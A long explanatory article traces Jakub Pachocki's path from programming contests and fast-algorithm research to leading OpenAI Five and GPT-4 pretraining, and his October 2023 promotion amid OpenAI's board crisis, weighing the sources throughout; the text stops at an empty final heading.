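# How Jakub Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in May 2024

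## Programming contests, algorithm theory and the move to OpenAI

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is broadly human-level or better, and to ensure that everyone benefits from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, was chief scientist, the company's senior research post, until 14 May 2024, when OpenAI announced that he was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him.

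Pachocki, a Polish computer scientist, had by then worked at OpenAI for about seven years and had led the development of the language model GPT-4 as director of research, according to Science in Poland's *Polish computer scientist announced as Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. Before working on AI, he competed in programming contests and then worked on the theory of algorithms. For several years he thought machines able to reason were a long way off.

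### The contest record

In a programming contest, competitors write programs to solve precisely stated problems. Each program must give the right output for every permitted input within a time limit. Suppose the task is to find the two closest values in a list of a million numbers. A program that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons and runs out of time. A better one sorts the list first, which takes roughly 20 million comparisons, and then compares only neighbours. Most of the work is finding the faster method, and the rest is coding it correctly. In Science in Poland's *Jakub Pachocki of UW triumphs in Google programming competition* (2012), Pachocki described contest programming as "more like mathematical work or solving logic puzzles" than building a website.

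Pachocki, a native of Gdańsk, went to the Third High School in neighbouring Gdynia because its computer science teacher, Ryszard Szubartowski, had a record of training contest programmers. (English transcripts of Pachocki's interviews get the teacher's name wrong, and one puts the school in Gdańsk.) Szymon Sidor, later his closest collaborator at OpenAI, was a schoolmate. In the Before AGI podcast episode *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), Pachocki recalled spending about two months of every year at computer science camps. Sidor said in OpenAI's *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025) that they were more like colleagues at school and became best friends only later.

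In 2009 Pachocki won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world contest for secondary-school pupils. The olympiad's archive lists eight tasks over two days that year. The organisers grade each program automatically by running it on prepared test files. The narrator of This is IT's *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025), a Polish video interview, credits Pachocki with six top placings at international olympiads. This looks like a confusion with the Polish national olympiad, where he reached the final six times.

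Pachocki's best contest year was 2012, when he was a student at the University of Warsaw. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) held its World Finals there on 17 May, with 112 teams left from a field that AFP's *Russian whizzes win global collegiate IT contest* (2012) put at 25,000 students from more than 2,200 universities. Each team of three shares one computer for five hours. Teams are ranked by problems solved and then by time, with a time penalty for each wrong submission. Pachocki, Tomasz Kulczyński and Wojciech Śmietanka solved nine of the 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University of IT, Mechanics and Optics also solved nine but won on time, with 1,170 penalty points to Warsaw's 1,547, according to CPHOF, an online archive of contest results. Communications of the ACM also names Pachocki in the Warsaw team and describes the two teams as neck and neck with seconds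 to go.

The contest awards gold medals to several of the leading teams, so Warsaw's second place also earned gold. Science in Poland's *University of Warsaw students win 4th place in an international team programming contest* lists five golds for Warsaw over the years but only two first places.

Pachocki, competing as "meret", came third in Google Code Jam, a contest for individuals, in 2011. It had more than 30,000 registered entrants, according to the organisers' announcement, *We Have a Winner!* (Furrow, 2011). He blamed a simple mistake in one task for missing first place. At the 2012 final in New York, 25 finalists had four hours to solve five problems worth 200 points in all. Pachocki and the American Neal Wu both scored 121, but the CPHOF standings put Pachocki first because his penalty time was about two and a half hours and Wu's was nearly four. He told Science in Poland that he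 had again made a small mistake near the end, but this time had enough points anyway.

He worked as a programmer at Facebook in California that summer, and said he had not decided whether to work for a large company, run his own business or do academic work.

### Faster algorithms at Carnegie Mellon

Pachocki initially chose academic work, taking his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Gary Miller. His 2016 thesis was "Graphs and Beyond: Faster Algorithms for High Dimensional Convex Optimization". Convex optimization means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, which has no false bottoms where a search could get stuck. As in a programming contest, the aim is a fast method, but the researcher must also prove a bound on its running time that holds for inputs of any size.

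One result from 2014 concerns systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a table of known coefficients, b is a list of known values and x is the list of unknowns. The system is symmetric diagonally dominant (SDD) if A mirrors itself across its diagonal and each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For example, the table with rows (3, −1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (−2, −1, 3) meets both conditions. It also describes a network of three nodes joined by links of weight 1, 2 and 1. If the links are wires and the weights are their conductances, solving the system gives the voltages that produce a given set of currents.

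Here n is the number of unknowns, three in this case, and m is the number of nonzero entries, nine in this case. Some papers use m for the number of links in the network, which changes the bounds only by a constant factor. Systems like this arise in physical simulation, computer vision and finding the greatest flow a network can carry. They can have millions of unknowns but few nonzero entries per row, so a method whose running time grows roughly in line with m is far faster than textbook elimination, whose running time can grow with the cube of n.

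The previous best bound, about m log n steps, came from *A nearly-m log n time solver for SDD linear systems* (Koutis, Miller and Peng, 2011, revised 2018). Pachocki and four co-authors reduced it to about m times the square root of log n in *Preconditioning in Expectation* (Cohen, Kyng and colleagues, 2014).

Both solvers improve a guess step by step. Write Y for the table of the system to be solved, and take a simpler table Z that resembles it. From a current guess x, the next guess is

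x′ = x − α Z⁻¹(Yx − b),

where α is a fixed step size. The bracket measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, and solving the simpler system turns that error into a correction. If Z were equal to Y, a single step with α = 1 would give the exact answer, but that step would be as hard as the original problem. So Z has to be much smaller. The usual recipe keeps a tree, which is a set of links that connects every node without forming a loop, and adds a random sample of the remaining links.

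The difficulty was deciding how many links to sample. Under the standard theory, Z must approximate Y well in every direction at once, and random sampling guarantees this only with an extra factor of log n in the number of samples. Other researchers had shown that good approximations exist without the extra factor, but the fastest known way to build them took time that grew with the cube of the input. Cohen and colleagues left out the extra samples and accepted that any single Z might fail the standard test. They proved that a step with a newly drawn Z still cuts the expected squared error by at least 1/40, so 28 steps are enough to halve it. A bad Z does no lasting harm because the next step uses a new one.

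The second obstacle was that the sampling needs a tree in which the detours are short. The "stretch" of a link is the length of the path between its ends along the tree, divided by the length of the link itself. If the tree contains only three sides of a square, the fourth side has stretch 3. The fastest known way to build a low-stretch tree took slightly more than m log n steps, which would have cancelled all the time saved. In *Stretching Stretch*, Miller, Pachocki and colleagues (2014) cut this to about m log log n. They allowed the tree to contain extra nodes, and they discounted very long detours by raising each stretch to a power below one. With a power of one half, for example, a stretch of 100 counts as 10.

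*Sparsified Cholesky Solvers for SDD linear systems* (2015) cites a paper on the whole solver by the seven people who between them wrote the two 2014 preprints. Only Pachocki and Richard Peng are named on both preprints, which suggests they had a central part in the work but doesn't show how much they contributed. The order of names doesn't show this either, because it is alphabetical.

The 2014 solver improved how running time grows with the size of the problem, but it was not obviously a faster program for anyone at the time. For a million unknowns, replacing log n with its square root reduces that factor from about 20 to about 4.5, but both bounds also include factors in log log n, and the newer bound has more of them. With logarithms to base 2 and every hidden constant set to one, the two bounds at n = 1,000,000 come to roughly 360m and 370m steps. Cohen and colleagues had not tried to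 reduce the log log factors and thought they might disappear altogether. *Robust and Practical Solution of Laplacian Equations by Approximate Elimination* (2023) credits the 2014 solver with getting below the time needed to sort the input by comparisons, and notes that a 2021 result has since come even closer to m.

The other result is about averages. The geometric median of a set of points a₁, …, aₙ is the point x that minimises the sum of the distances to them:

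f(x) = ‖x − a₁‖ + … + ‖x − aₙ‖.

The median of 0, 1 and 10 is 1, and the distances from it to the three numbers add up to 10. The mean is about 3.7, and the distances from it add up to about 12.7. If the 10 becomes 100, the median is still 1, but the mean rises to about 33.7. The geometric median resists outliers in the same way in any number of dimensions, and it stays a good estimate even if up to half of the data is arbitrarily wrong.

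The geometric median of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to them. On a line, it can be read off a sorted list. In higher dimensions no general formula exists, even for five points, and the best-known method, from 1937, does not always converge. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (2016), which Pachocki wrote with Cohen, Lee, Miller and one other researcher, gave an algorithm that takes on the order of nd log³(1/ε) steps. Here nd is the size of the input, n points in d dimensions, and ε is the fraction by which the total distance may exceed the minimum. The number of steps in one of the fastest earlier methods included a factor of ε to the power −8/3. For an error of one in a million that factor is 10¹⁶, whereas log³(1/ε) is about 8,000.

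The algorithm belongs to the family of interior point methods, which replace a hard function with a series of smoother ones. In this case the smooth version is

f_t(x) = the sum over all points of gᵢ − ln(1 + gᵢ), where gᵢ = √(1 + t²‖x − aᵢ‖²).

For large t, each term comes close to t times the distance, so the lowest point of f_t approaches the true median as t grows. The method tracks that lowest point as it increases t. Under ordinary theory, t can increase only slightly at each step, and the number of steps grows with the square root of n, so a million points would need on the order of a thousand steps.

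The main idea is that when t grows by a constant factor, the lowest point of f_t can move far only in the direction in which f_t is flattest, and it barely moves in any other direction. The algorithm therefore finds this "bad direction", searches along it for a good starting point, and runs ordinary descent from there. This lets it take long steps along the path, and the number of steps grows only with log(n/ε).

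### AlphaGo and the change of field

In the This is IT interview, Pachocki explained why he worked on such problems instead of on AI. When he began his doctorate, around 2013 or 2014, he reasoned that an algorithm with a proof behind it would keep working as computers grew, even if cruder methods beat it at the time. He cared more about what computers could do in 50 years than what they could do then. He thought AI that truly reasoned would need much larger machines and much firmer mathematics.

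Deep learning had no such foundations. It trains neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters, by gradually changing those numbers to improve the output. Nobody could prove that training found the best parameters. The method was getting good at recognising images, but Pachocki could not tell whether it would scale, meaning keep improving mainly through more computation, data and parameters.

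AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, changed Pachocki's mind in 2016. He understood how computers played chess well. They searched through enormous numbers of moves using hand-written rules of thumb. Go allows far too many moves for that, and he took the failure of earlier Go programs as evidence of "something deep that we're missing". AlphaGo guided its search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from self-play, in which a system improves by playing copies of itself. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and rewards good results.

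Pachocki told Before AGI that the Go result impressed him because it used the same kind of network that already worked for images. Cleverer hand-written rules would have impressed him less. He also found it easier to imagine AI progressing from games to contest problems and then to writing scientific papers than getting there from labelling pictures. He began to wonder whether researchers should study deep learning by experiment, like a physical phenomenon, rather than trying to complete a theory of it first.

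Pachocki recalled this in 2025, after his change of course had succeeded, but the papers from 2014 to 2016 are consistent with his account, since they are proofs about algorithms and contain no neural networks. The host of Before AGI also remembered Pachocki coming into the office and saying it was time to do AI, when he had two job offers to choose between.

By then Pachocki was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. At Harvard he moved towards machine learning and talked at length with Aleksander Mądry, a specialist in network flows who had reached similar conclusions. He joined OpenAI in 2017, by his account half a year after finishing his doctorate. Science in Poland still called him a Harvard postdoc in its report on his 2024 appointment, which must have come from an old biography.

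OpenAI had been trying to recruit him for some time. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, had written to him first from Facebook's AI laboratory and later from OpenAI. As Pachocki understood it, Zaremba planned to hire people who had done well in contests. Filip Wolski and Marcin Andrychowicz, whom Pachocki knew and wanted to work with, were already at OpenAI. He also interviewed with Sutskever and Alec Radford, the researcher who later developed the first GPT language model, and remembered it as a great experience. As the host remembered it, the conversation with Sutskever had decided Pachocki's choice between the two offers.

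Sidor arrived slightly earlier, by a less direct route. He had gone to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for robotics, moved into deep learning, and applied to DeepMind, which turned him down. OpenAI's funding looked serious to him, and he knew that Pachocki and Wolski planned to go. The talk of building AGI did not attract him because he found it hard to believe. Pachocki called the two of them recent converts who lacked Sutskever's long-standing faith in deep learning. Sutskever asked him on his first day whether he would like to join a new project to build a system that could play the video game Dota 2.

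## Leading OpenAI Five and the pretraining of GPT-4

Pachocki accepted, and the project grew into OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. When OpenAI announced his appointment as chief scientist five years later, it named OpenAI Five and GPT-4 as the projects he had led (OpenAI, 2024).

### An experiment that was supposed to fail

OpenAI chose Dota 2 largely for practical reasons. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), co-founder Greg Brockman recalled going down a list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch until he reached one that ran on Linux and that outside programs could control. His colleague Rafał Józefowicz spent about three months writing a bot with hand-coded rules. When Sidor returned from a holiday, Pachocki had built a reinforcement learning bot in a week or two, and it was beating the hand-coded one. The team of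 about ten people worked first on a simplified one-on-one version of the game and later on the full game.

Much of OpenAI's reinforcement learning work at the time went into inventing new algorithms. Pachocki told Before AGI that he and Sidor took a "slightly contrary" approach and built infrastructure to run an existing algorithm on far more computers. They did not expect this to solve Dota 2, but wanted to learn where the algorithm would fail so that they could rethink their approach. The algorithm kept working, and they spent two years removing bottlenecks.

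In *Jakub and Szymon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, tells the same story and adds that conventional wisdom held that reinforcement learning did not scale. Both accounts date from after the project succeeded, but Sidor described the work the same way in November 2017, before training of the five-player system began. He told Y Combinator that scaling up algorithms the team already had was usually the fastest way to improve, and that machine learning science had taken perhaps a few person-weeks.

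### Why Dota 2 is hard for a machine

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero", and a team wins by destroying a particular structure in the enemy base. A game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). By comparison, a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. With so many choices, it is hard to work out which ones led to a win.

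Each team also sees only the parts of the map near its own units and must infer what the enemy is doing elsewhere. At each step, the system received about 16,000 values describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a Go position about 250.

The team made the game somewhat easier by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts also handled item purchases. The system read data directly from the game instead of from a screen, so it received everything visible to its side at once, whereas a person has to click around to see it.

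### The training loop

OpenAI Five's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, was a neural network with about 159 million parameters. Five copies of it controlled the five heroes. Training repeated a cycle:

1. Thousands of games ran in parallel. In 80% of them the newest policy played against itself, and in the rest it played against older versions.
2. The system scored what happened. Winning alone would give too little feedback, so the score also took account of events such as collecting resources and heroes dying. Each team's score had the other team's subtracted from it.
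3. An existing algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusted the parameters so that actions with better results than expected became more likely.
4. The game machines fetched the new parameters, about once a minute, and carried on playing.

The training gave less weight to rewards further in the future. If each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, and a step lasts T seconds, the policy looks ahead over a horizon of roughly

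H = T / (1 − γ).

Here T was 0.133 seconds, so γ = 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When the researchers trained a skilled agent further with horizons of six to 12 minutes, it won more often. This suggests that the ordinary algorithm could plan over thousands of steps, which people had doubted.

At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors computed each update, using about 2.9 million time steps of play. More hardware helped, but less than proportionally. In small experiments on early training, an eightfold increase in the data per update made learning about 2.5 times faster. The data also had to be fresh. At first the game machines sent data only after a game finished, when some of it could be hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In the final system they sent data every 34 seconds of play. Reusing the same data even two or three times could halve the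 speed of learning. Scaling up therefore took a lot of engineering as well as money, which fits what Pachocki and Sidor said about how they spent their time.

### Changing the game without starting again

Valve, the publisher, kept updating Dota 2, and the team kept changing the network. Starting again each time would have thrown away months of training. Instead the developers used what they called surgery, which converts the old network into a new one that behaves the same way. In the simplest case, if π is the old policy and π̂ the new one, then

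π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o.

For example, a new input can start with connections of weight zero, so it changes nothing at first, and the model can then learn to use it during training. The team performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months and switched to a new version of the game eight days before playing the world champions.

To check how well this had worked, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch on the final setup. It took two months and about a fifth of the original's computation, and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Surgery had still saved time during development, since they estimated that restarting after every major change would have stretched ten months to 40.

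### The results

The main run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and 180 of those days were spent training. It used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total was roughly 7 × 10²² operations. The model was 20 times larger than AlphaGo and trained for 25 times as long.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. Two games against one team could not rule out weaknesses that other players might exploit, so OpenAI let the public play against the system from 18 to 21 April. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Human players abandoned 3,140 of those games. Without them, the system still won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so the restricted choice of heroes seems a more important qualification.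 Its 42 losses were to only 29 teams.

The paper lists its 25 authors in roughly alphabetical order. Its contribution notes credit Pachocki and Sidor with setting the research direction and building the first version of Rapid, the platform that spread the training over many machines. This strongly supports calling Pachocki a leader of the project, though he shared the role with Sidor, and Brockman and Józefowicz had started the work before Pachocki or Sidor joined.

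### From games to the science of training

The Org's directory profile, *Jakub Pachocki*, lists him as leading research on the Dota team from 2017, the reasoning team from 2019 and the science of deep learning from 2021, and becoming "Principal of Research" in November 2021. A directory is weak evidence for exact dates, but the sequence suggests that OpenAI compressed the timeline in its 2024 biography, which described him as spearheading OpenAI Five as director of research, a post he reached later.

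The science of deep learning means finding out by experiment why training succeeds or fails. Pachocki told Before AGI that neural networks often learn even when the code contains a mistake, which may show up only as slightly worse results. One such mistake affected pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The mathematics assumes that each batch of text is a random sample of the whole collection. Because terabytes of text are awkward to handle, OpenAI had taken shortcuts that left its batches not properly random. The fix took a few days to design and a few more to build, and brought a modest improvement.

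A larger problem was how to choose the settings for a big training run. One of them is the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Researchers normally try many values, but they cannot do that with a model they can afford to train only once. Trying values on a small model is cheaper, but the best value for a small model can be wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and eight colleagues, reports an experiment in which the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the network's width (the number of units in a layer) grew from 256 to 8,192.

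A very small network shows why. Take one input x, n units in the middle and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

A training step adds to each v some multiple θ of the matching u, which adds θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) to the bracket. If each u is about 1 in size, that is about 256θ in the narrow network and 8,192θ in the wide one, so a step that suits the narrow network can destabilize the wide one. A lower learning rate everywhere would prevent this, but other parts of a wide network would then hardly learn. Yang and Hu's method scales each layer separately. Here it divides the step for v by n, so the added term stays near θ at any width. The best settings for a small model then also work well for a large one.

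They tested this on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They chose settings on a version with 40 million parameters and copied them to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model. The resulting model outperformed the original GPT-3 of the same size and roughly matched one twice as big. It also used higher numerical precision and a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates words in a text to one another, so the tuning may not account for all of the improvement. The method does not carry over settings that stop a model from memorising a small dataset.

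Pachocki is eighth of the ten authors, who are not listed alphabetically. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) cites a 2021 conference version with the same ten names. Yang and Hu, the joint first authors, listed Microsoft addresses and deserve the main credit. But five of the ten, including Pachocki and Sidor, later worked on optimisation and architecture for GPT-4. They plausibly used the method there, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

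### Predicting GPT-4 before training it

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but described how it predicted the outcome of pretraining. GPT-4 learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss measures how badly a model does this. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39.

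The team trained much smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are numbers found by fitting. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with any amount of computation, because text is never fully predictable.

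Here is an example with invented numbers. Measure computation so that the full run is C = 1, and suppose three small runs give these losses:

| Computation, C | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, first by 2 and then by 1. The curve that fits has a = 0.25, b ≈ −0.15 and c = 1. The next two reductions should be 0.5 and 0.25, so the predicted loss for the full run is 1.25. Someone who left out the constant c might assume the loss would keep falling by a third each time, as it did between the last two runs, and predict 0.89.

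OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. It tested the prediction on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and the final loss came out very close. Accurate prediction mattered because adjusting settings and repeating a run of that size was not feasible. If the loss had drifted off the predicted curve, it would also have suggested that something was wrong.

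The team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, because researchers cannot tell from a low loss which skills a model will have. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

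### What the GPT-4 credits show

OpenAI names 18 core contributors to pretraining. Pachocki's entry is "Overall lead, optimization lead", and nobody else has the overall title for that stage. He also appears among the people who built the distributed training infrastructure, worked on optimisation and architecture, and watched over the training run. Outside pretraining, the report lists him under capability evaluations, the software library for evaluations, and writing. Other people led much of the rest:

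| Work on GPT-4 | People credited with leading it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining overall | Jakub Pachocki |
| Optimisation | Jakub Pachocki, with Szymon Sidor as vice lead |
| Architecture and data | Nick Ryder, with Alex Paino as vice lead |
| Infrastructure | Greg Brockman |
| Predicting capabilities | Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment overall | John Schulman |

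The credits support saying that Pachocki led the pretraining of GPT-4, but not that he led its development as a whole. Pretraining mattered most for exam results, though. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%, and OpenAI found that later training made little difference to exam scores in general. Later training did help GPT-4 refuse dangerous requests and avoid common falsehoods. GPT-4 was still poor at contest programming, Pachocki's old field, rating below the fifth percentile on the website Codeforces.

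Sutskever appears only under "Additional contributions", with Altman and four others, probably more because of how OpenAI sorted executives than because of how much he did. He was still the better-known face of the research. When GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) quoted him on a "recipe for producing magic" and described Pachocki as "a member of OpenAI's technical staff". Pachocki said a larger model and more pretraining data seemed to account for part of the drop in made-up answers. Analytics India Magazine reported that Altman singled out Pachocki for his leadership of pretraining and said "we wouldn't be here without him".

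### Who turned OpenAI towards scaling?

OpenAI's 2024 announcement also called Pachocki "instrumental in refocusing the company's vision towards scaling deep learning systems". The best evidence for this is OpenAI Five, which showed that an existing algorithm could do far more with more computation, while many of Pachocki's colleagues were looking for new algorithms. The host of Before AGI, who visited OpenAI in those years, remembered people each pursuing their own slightly wacky idea, and Dota as one of the few long-term, focused projects.

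The shift had other sources too. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's conviction to around 2017 and attributes it to several projects, including self-play, robotics and, "in retrospect most notably", a language model. Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever built that model by training a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that it had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones without being taught to. By November 2017, Brockman had told Y Combinator that the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller model, and that he expected qualitatively different behaviour from larger ones once the hardware allowed it.

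The publications on language models also support this. Radford and Sutskever co-wrote the first GPT paper in 2018 and the GPT-2 paper in 2019. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, including Radford, wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which fitted curves of the kind OpenAI later used for GPT-4. Pachocki did not co-write any of the three. Altman has also traced many current advances to Radford's work, according to a second-hand summary by Coinlive.

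OpenAI's statement therefore seems fair if it means that Pachocki was one of several people behind the change. He and Sidor made the case for scaling in reinforcement learning, and he later led the training run that took language models to a new size. He did not start the scaling of language models and has not claimed to. When the host of Before AGI suggested that Radford had stumbled on the GPT approach, Pachocki corrected him, saying that Radford and Sutskever had been looking in that direction for a while.

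## From director of research to chief scientist, October 2023 to May 2024

In autumn 2023, probably in October, Altman promoted Pachocki to director of research, which put him level with Sutskever, who had been his superior. Within weeks the board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's support, and Pachocki resigned. Altman and Pachocki both came back, and six months later Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. Accounts differ on when the promotion happened, what it changed and how much it had to do with the crisis.

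### Dating the promotion

The earliest evidence is a New York Times article from the weekend of Altman's dismissal, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. It reported that Pachocki had become director of research "in recent weeks". Two people familiar with the matter told the Times that he had moved from a position below Sutskever to one alongside him. A December Times article, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, reported that Altman had promoted "another OpenAI researcher" to Sutskever's level in October. It does not name the researcher, but the description fits Pachocki.

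Some later biographies give 2021 instead. That may be the date of an earlier post, since The Org's directory has Pachocki becoming "Principal of Research" in November 2021. OpenAI's 2024 biography connects the director's post with GPT-4 and OpenAI Five but gives no date for it.

October 2023 is much better supported, because the Times published its reports within weeks of the promotion and drew on people who knew about it. That date also means Pachocki was not yet director of research when he led either of the projects OpenAI named, since OpenAI Five retired in 2019 and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. He may have used a similar title before, with only his rank changing in October, but the Times described a promotion to the post itself.

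### What Microsoft's technology chief wrote

Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, gave the most detailed account of the promotion's effects. Early on Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after the dismissal, he emailed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other senior colleagues to help one of them put together a timeline.

The email became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's founding mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026. The news site Indian Television printed the full email in *Why Sam Altman was fired*. The opening of that version matches the one Internal Tech Emails published from the court record in *The fate of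 civilization is at stake* (2026).

Scott thought Sutskever had fallen out with Altman over computing power and over Pachocki. ChatGPT's success had drawn staff and graphics processors towards OpenAI's products, and the researchers who trained new models wanted more of both. In Scott's view, Pachocki, "moreso than Ilya", had been making the breakthroughs that drove OpenAI forward, so Altman had promoted him and put him in charge of "the major model research directions". Scott believed Sutskever had found it very hard to see someone who used to work for him become the leader, and perhaps harder still to see Pachocki solving a problem on which Sutskever had spent years "with little or no progress".

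Scott added that in an ordinary company, an employee who disliked such a decision could appeal to the boss and then had to accept the answer or leave. But Sutskever was also a founder and board member, so he could take his case to the board.

On this account, the promotion was more than a change of title. The Times described two men of equal rank, while Scott called Pachocki "the leader". Both could be right if the men had the same formal rank but Pachocki ran the most important work.

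Scott was in a good position to judge OpenAI's technical progress, because Microsoft supplied much of its computing power and Altman was pressing Microsoft for more. He was also writing privately and had no obvious reason to flatter Pachocki. But he worked outside OpenAI and offered only "our best understanding" of what had happened. He had learned of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. His account of Sutskever's feelings was presumably second-hand, and he didn't name a source.

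By that weekend Microsoft was also backing Altman, and Nadella had already suggested that Altman join the company. The board's stated concern was Altman's honesty, but an explanation based on Sutskever's hurt pride was more convenient for Altman's allies.

### What Sutskever and his lawyer have said

The Times, too, reported that Sutskever saw the October promotion as a slight. Two anonymous sources told the paper that he had warned several directors he might quit, and that the board took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Sutskever's lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit, but that denial doesn't address whether he resented the promotion. If the sources were directors, they would have known first-hand what Sutskever told them, but they would also have had a reason to defend the board's decision.

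Sutskever gave his own version under oath on 1 October 2025, in a pretrial deposition in the Musk case. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers a 52-page memo that he wrote in 2023 for the three independent directors, at their request. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in their trial coverage, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, that Sutskever confirmed writing the memo.

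In a part of the memo about Pachocki, Sutskever accused Altman of "pitting Jakub against Ilya" and of undermining both Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever what the lie had been, he replied that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". The lawyer then asked whether he had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected and the questioning moved on.

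In this answer, Sutskever complained about Altman. He did not accuse Pachocki of anything or argue that Pachocki had not deserved promotion. The complaint is vague enough that it could cover Altman promising each man the final say over research, or a smaller inconsistency about who reported to whom.

Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had told him, but he could only have known what Altman told Pachocki if he was present or if someone passed it on. He testified that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He said he had relied on her account of another episode in the memo, a dispute about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". That admission is a reason for caution about the rest of the memo. He also said that he had shown the memo to nobody at OpenAI, except possibly Murati, before sending it to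 the directors, so Pachocki had no chance to correct it.

His interests conflicted. He had argued for dismissing Altman and had reason to justify that, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

Altman told the court in May 2026 that he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, and that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". This is a general denial, so it doesn't establish what he told the two researchers in 2023.

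Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. If so, he wanted Altman gone long before October 2023, and Pachocki's promotion cannot have been the original reason. It may still have added to his grievances or affected when he acted. The Times reported in November that he objected to his diminished role and worried that Altman paid too little attention to the dangers of AI. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Helen Toner, an independent director, testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. Scott's email is probably better evidence of Pachocki's standing in November 2023 than of why the board voted as it did.

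### Which research Scott meant

Scott wrote that Pachocki had made "truly stunning progress" and that the pace had picked up in the previous few weeks, but he didn't name the work. He most likely meant the research that led to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In July 2025 Pachocki told Before AGI that this had been the big focus "for the past two years or so", or since about mid-2023.

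He explained the problem with a mathematical example. A model like GPT-4 benefits from writing out its steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. But GPT-4 had learned by predicting human text, so its steps largely imitated how a person might approach the problem. People solving a problem don't usually ask how someone else would think about it. A neural network also works very differently from a human brain, so the human way of setting out the steps might not be the best one for it.

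Pachocki and his colleagues wanted models to develop their own ways of thinking. He said this took many bug fixes and some insights from a couple of other OpenAI researchers. Eventually the models began to produce chains of thought that were still in readable English but had moved away from the human-like ones they started with. Pachocki called this "a big moment for us" and said the work led to o1-preview and o3.

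The starting date fits Scott's email, and reasoning fits his description of a problem that had gone unsolved despite several years of effort. But Pachocki did not say when the breakthrough came, so the link is an inference. The Org lists him as leading a reasoning team from 2019, so the subject was not new to him in 2023.

### Resignation and return

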